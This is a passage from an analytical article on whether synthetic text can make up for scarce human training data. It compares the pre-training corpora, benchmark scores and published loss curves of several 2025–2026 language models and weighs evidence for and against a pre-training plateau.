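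Trinity Large took the opposite approach. The American company Arcee built it with two partners, and it has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. One of the partners, DatologyAI, prepared the text and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in many languages and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of these were used once, they would make up nearly half of the 17 trillion training tokens. The motive was probably efficiency, since DatologyAI had already reported in *BeyondWeb* that rewritten pages sped up training considerably. Sirovatka and colleagues report that training finished without any sudden jumps in loss, which shows that training was stable but not that synthetic text was better than the alternative.

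The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens and presents this as evidence that synthetic data can be a major part of pre-training at scale. The datasets it released include mathematical solutions, dialogues, reasoning about code, planning exercises, games and rewritten documents. The team chose the proportions of its training mixture by predicting how each option would score on benchmarks at full scale, instead of relying on scores from small models. This led it to a mixture that still had a lot of web text, even though trillions of synthetic tokens were available.

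Four of the K2-Horizon models, ranging from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Their loss curves were nearly identical once the team adjusted for scale. This is good evidence that a corpus with a large synthetic share can support predictable training. It doesn't show how the models would have done on human text alone, because all four used the same mixture.

### Why benchmark scores don't settle it

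All three teams report good results. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 97.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. The largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most programming and agent tests against four other open models released around the same time, though it was weaker on expert-level science. But the three flagship models differ in many ways apart from their use of synthetic data.

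| | MAI-Thinking-1 | Trinity Large | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 400 billion | 375 billion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 13 billion | 23 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 17 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| Approximate pre-training computation | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The teams also used different methods after pre-training, which can change scores greatly. For K2-Horizon, the institute trained five expert models by reinforcement learning and merged them. A high score might be due mostly to that stage rather than to the pre-training text.

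Microsoft AI avoids benchmarks even when it compares its own pre-trained models. It found that leaked test questions were common in public code, so adding data meant to improve programming could also raise scores on tests of obscure general knowledge. Scores also depend on whether a model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions, and on formatting details such as which invisible character ends a line. The company therefore relies on loss over nearly 40 private datasets, including worked graduate-level problems and its own unpublished code.

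Nobody seems to have published a pair of models this large that differ only in whether they trained on synthetic text. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute because their results can change at larger scale. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of human text, one heavy in code and one heavy in science. With 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on unseen science text. With 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, the science-heavy mixture led at first, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it partway through training, even on science.

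Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources with good scientific content but many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. If this is right, synthetic text, which also tends to be less varied than human writing, could help in a small experiment and fall behind in a large one, much as the theory of a missing tail predicts. But the company offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, and mixtures it tested later kept their ranking when it scaled them up.

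### The argument over a plateau

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the best-known public case that training data is scarce. He said that pre-training as people knew it would end because computation keeps growing while there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said that companies had already exhausted essentially all human knowledge for training in 2024. Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with what happened afterward. Alibaba doubled its corpus from 18 to 36 trillion tokens between September 2024 and spring 2025, although part of the increase was synthetic, and Microsoft AI later had text left over.

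The reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to support Sutskever's view. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and many users found it only slightly better than GPT-4o, although it cost far more. It also did worse than smaller reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. Some commentators concluded that making models larger had stopped improving them.

In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited Gemini 3's gains to better pre-training as well as better later training, and said he saw no limit ahead. He was describing his own company's new product, and Google didn't publish a loss curve that others could use to check his claims.

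Opinion had shifted by late 2026, and the new statements, unlike the earlier ones, came with measurements. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pre-training had kept improving but had become boring, so reinforcement learning got most of the attention. OpenAI's chief scientist suggests in an essay, summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

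### Losses from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's in December. The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. The companies used different test data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
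|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

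By these figures, a larger pre-training run did make GPT-4.5 a better model than GPT-4o. Its loss was 0.028 lower and it scored ten points higher on the index. It disappointed people because reinforcement learning had raised o3's score by more than twice as much, with almost no change in loss.

OpenAI's losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and started falling again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

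Anthropic's curve is steadier. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 0.027 a year. Among released models, it fell at a similar pace in 2026, from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 later that year. The sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026 appears mainly in unreleased models. Including the internal model from November raises the rate since April to 0.043 a year, but this compares an unreleased model with a released one.

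If a shortage of human text had brought pre-training loss near its floor, the loss should have levelled off. OpenAI's loss did level off between 2023 and 2025, but it then fell faster than before, although no large new supply of human text had appeared. This is strong evidence against the claim that pre-training has stopped improving models, but much weaker evidence that human text is still plentiful.

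The main caveat is that OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase. Developers can generate and check code more easily than other text, so progress there might continue even if ordinary prose ran short. A developer can also lower the loss on code by training on more of it. Microsoft AI trained 183 models on 61 mixtures of training data and found that, among models of the same size, those that predicted code best predicted web pages less well. Raschka likewise expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include.

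Part of the flat stretch could also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI says its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer the company introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model hasn't become worse. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, but doubts it.

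机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that changing the learning rate at the end of pre-training can also raise a model's loss without weakening the finished model. Microsoft AI, for example, reduced the learning rate less than usual because the model then did better after reinforcement learning.

Neither company has disclosed how much synthetic text its models trained on. Kaplan does list synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning among the things that still require enormous computation. It is therefore unclear from the falling losses whether synthetic data replaced missing human text or made little difference.

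### Why corpora have grown more slowly

Developers had less reason to enlarge their corpora after the shift to reinforcement learning, which was improving their models so much. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss, which suggests that they shared a pre-trained model or had very similar ones, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

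Improvements made after pre-training can't explain all the recent progress, because pre-training still contributes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast open reasoning models improve when their pre-trained base models have the same loss. They improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with an interval of 35 to 75%. The remaining progress presumably depended on better pre-training. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

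For OpenAI, there is a more mundane possible explanation that involves no shortage of text. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company tried to scale up pre-training for two years and failed, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The loss curve fits this explanation, but so far the explanation rests on outside reports and timing.

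Better use of data has also reduced the need for more text. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. By 2025, better data achieved the same test scores with a twelfth of the computation, and better models reduced the computation by a further factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

A twelvefold saving in computation over six years is about 1.5-fold a year. Because the best amount of text grows only with the square root of computation, the text needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 1.2 a year, or 1.4 if the savings from better models are included. That would make up for only part of the missing growth in corpora.

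The estimate may not hold for large models. Patel and Han measured performance with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and they expect careful selection to matter less when a model has the capacity to learn from poorer text. On the other hand, Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most recent gains in capability. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, as AI research becomes more productive. If so, developers could need far less text than forecast.

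Developers who publish details do not seem to have run out of text overall. MAI-Thinking-1 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, a sixth of what Meta used in 2024 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, while the smaller ones used 22 trillion. A team limited mainly by text would have trained its largest model on all of it, so cost or time probably mattered more.

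Scarcity is much more plausible in particular subjects. Microsoft AI wanted five times as much good mathematics as it could find, but left more than 90% of its general multilingual text unused. It repeated the mathematics it had, while the K2-Horizon team generated more.
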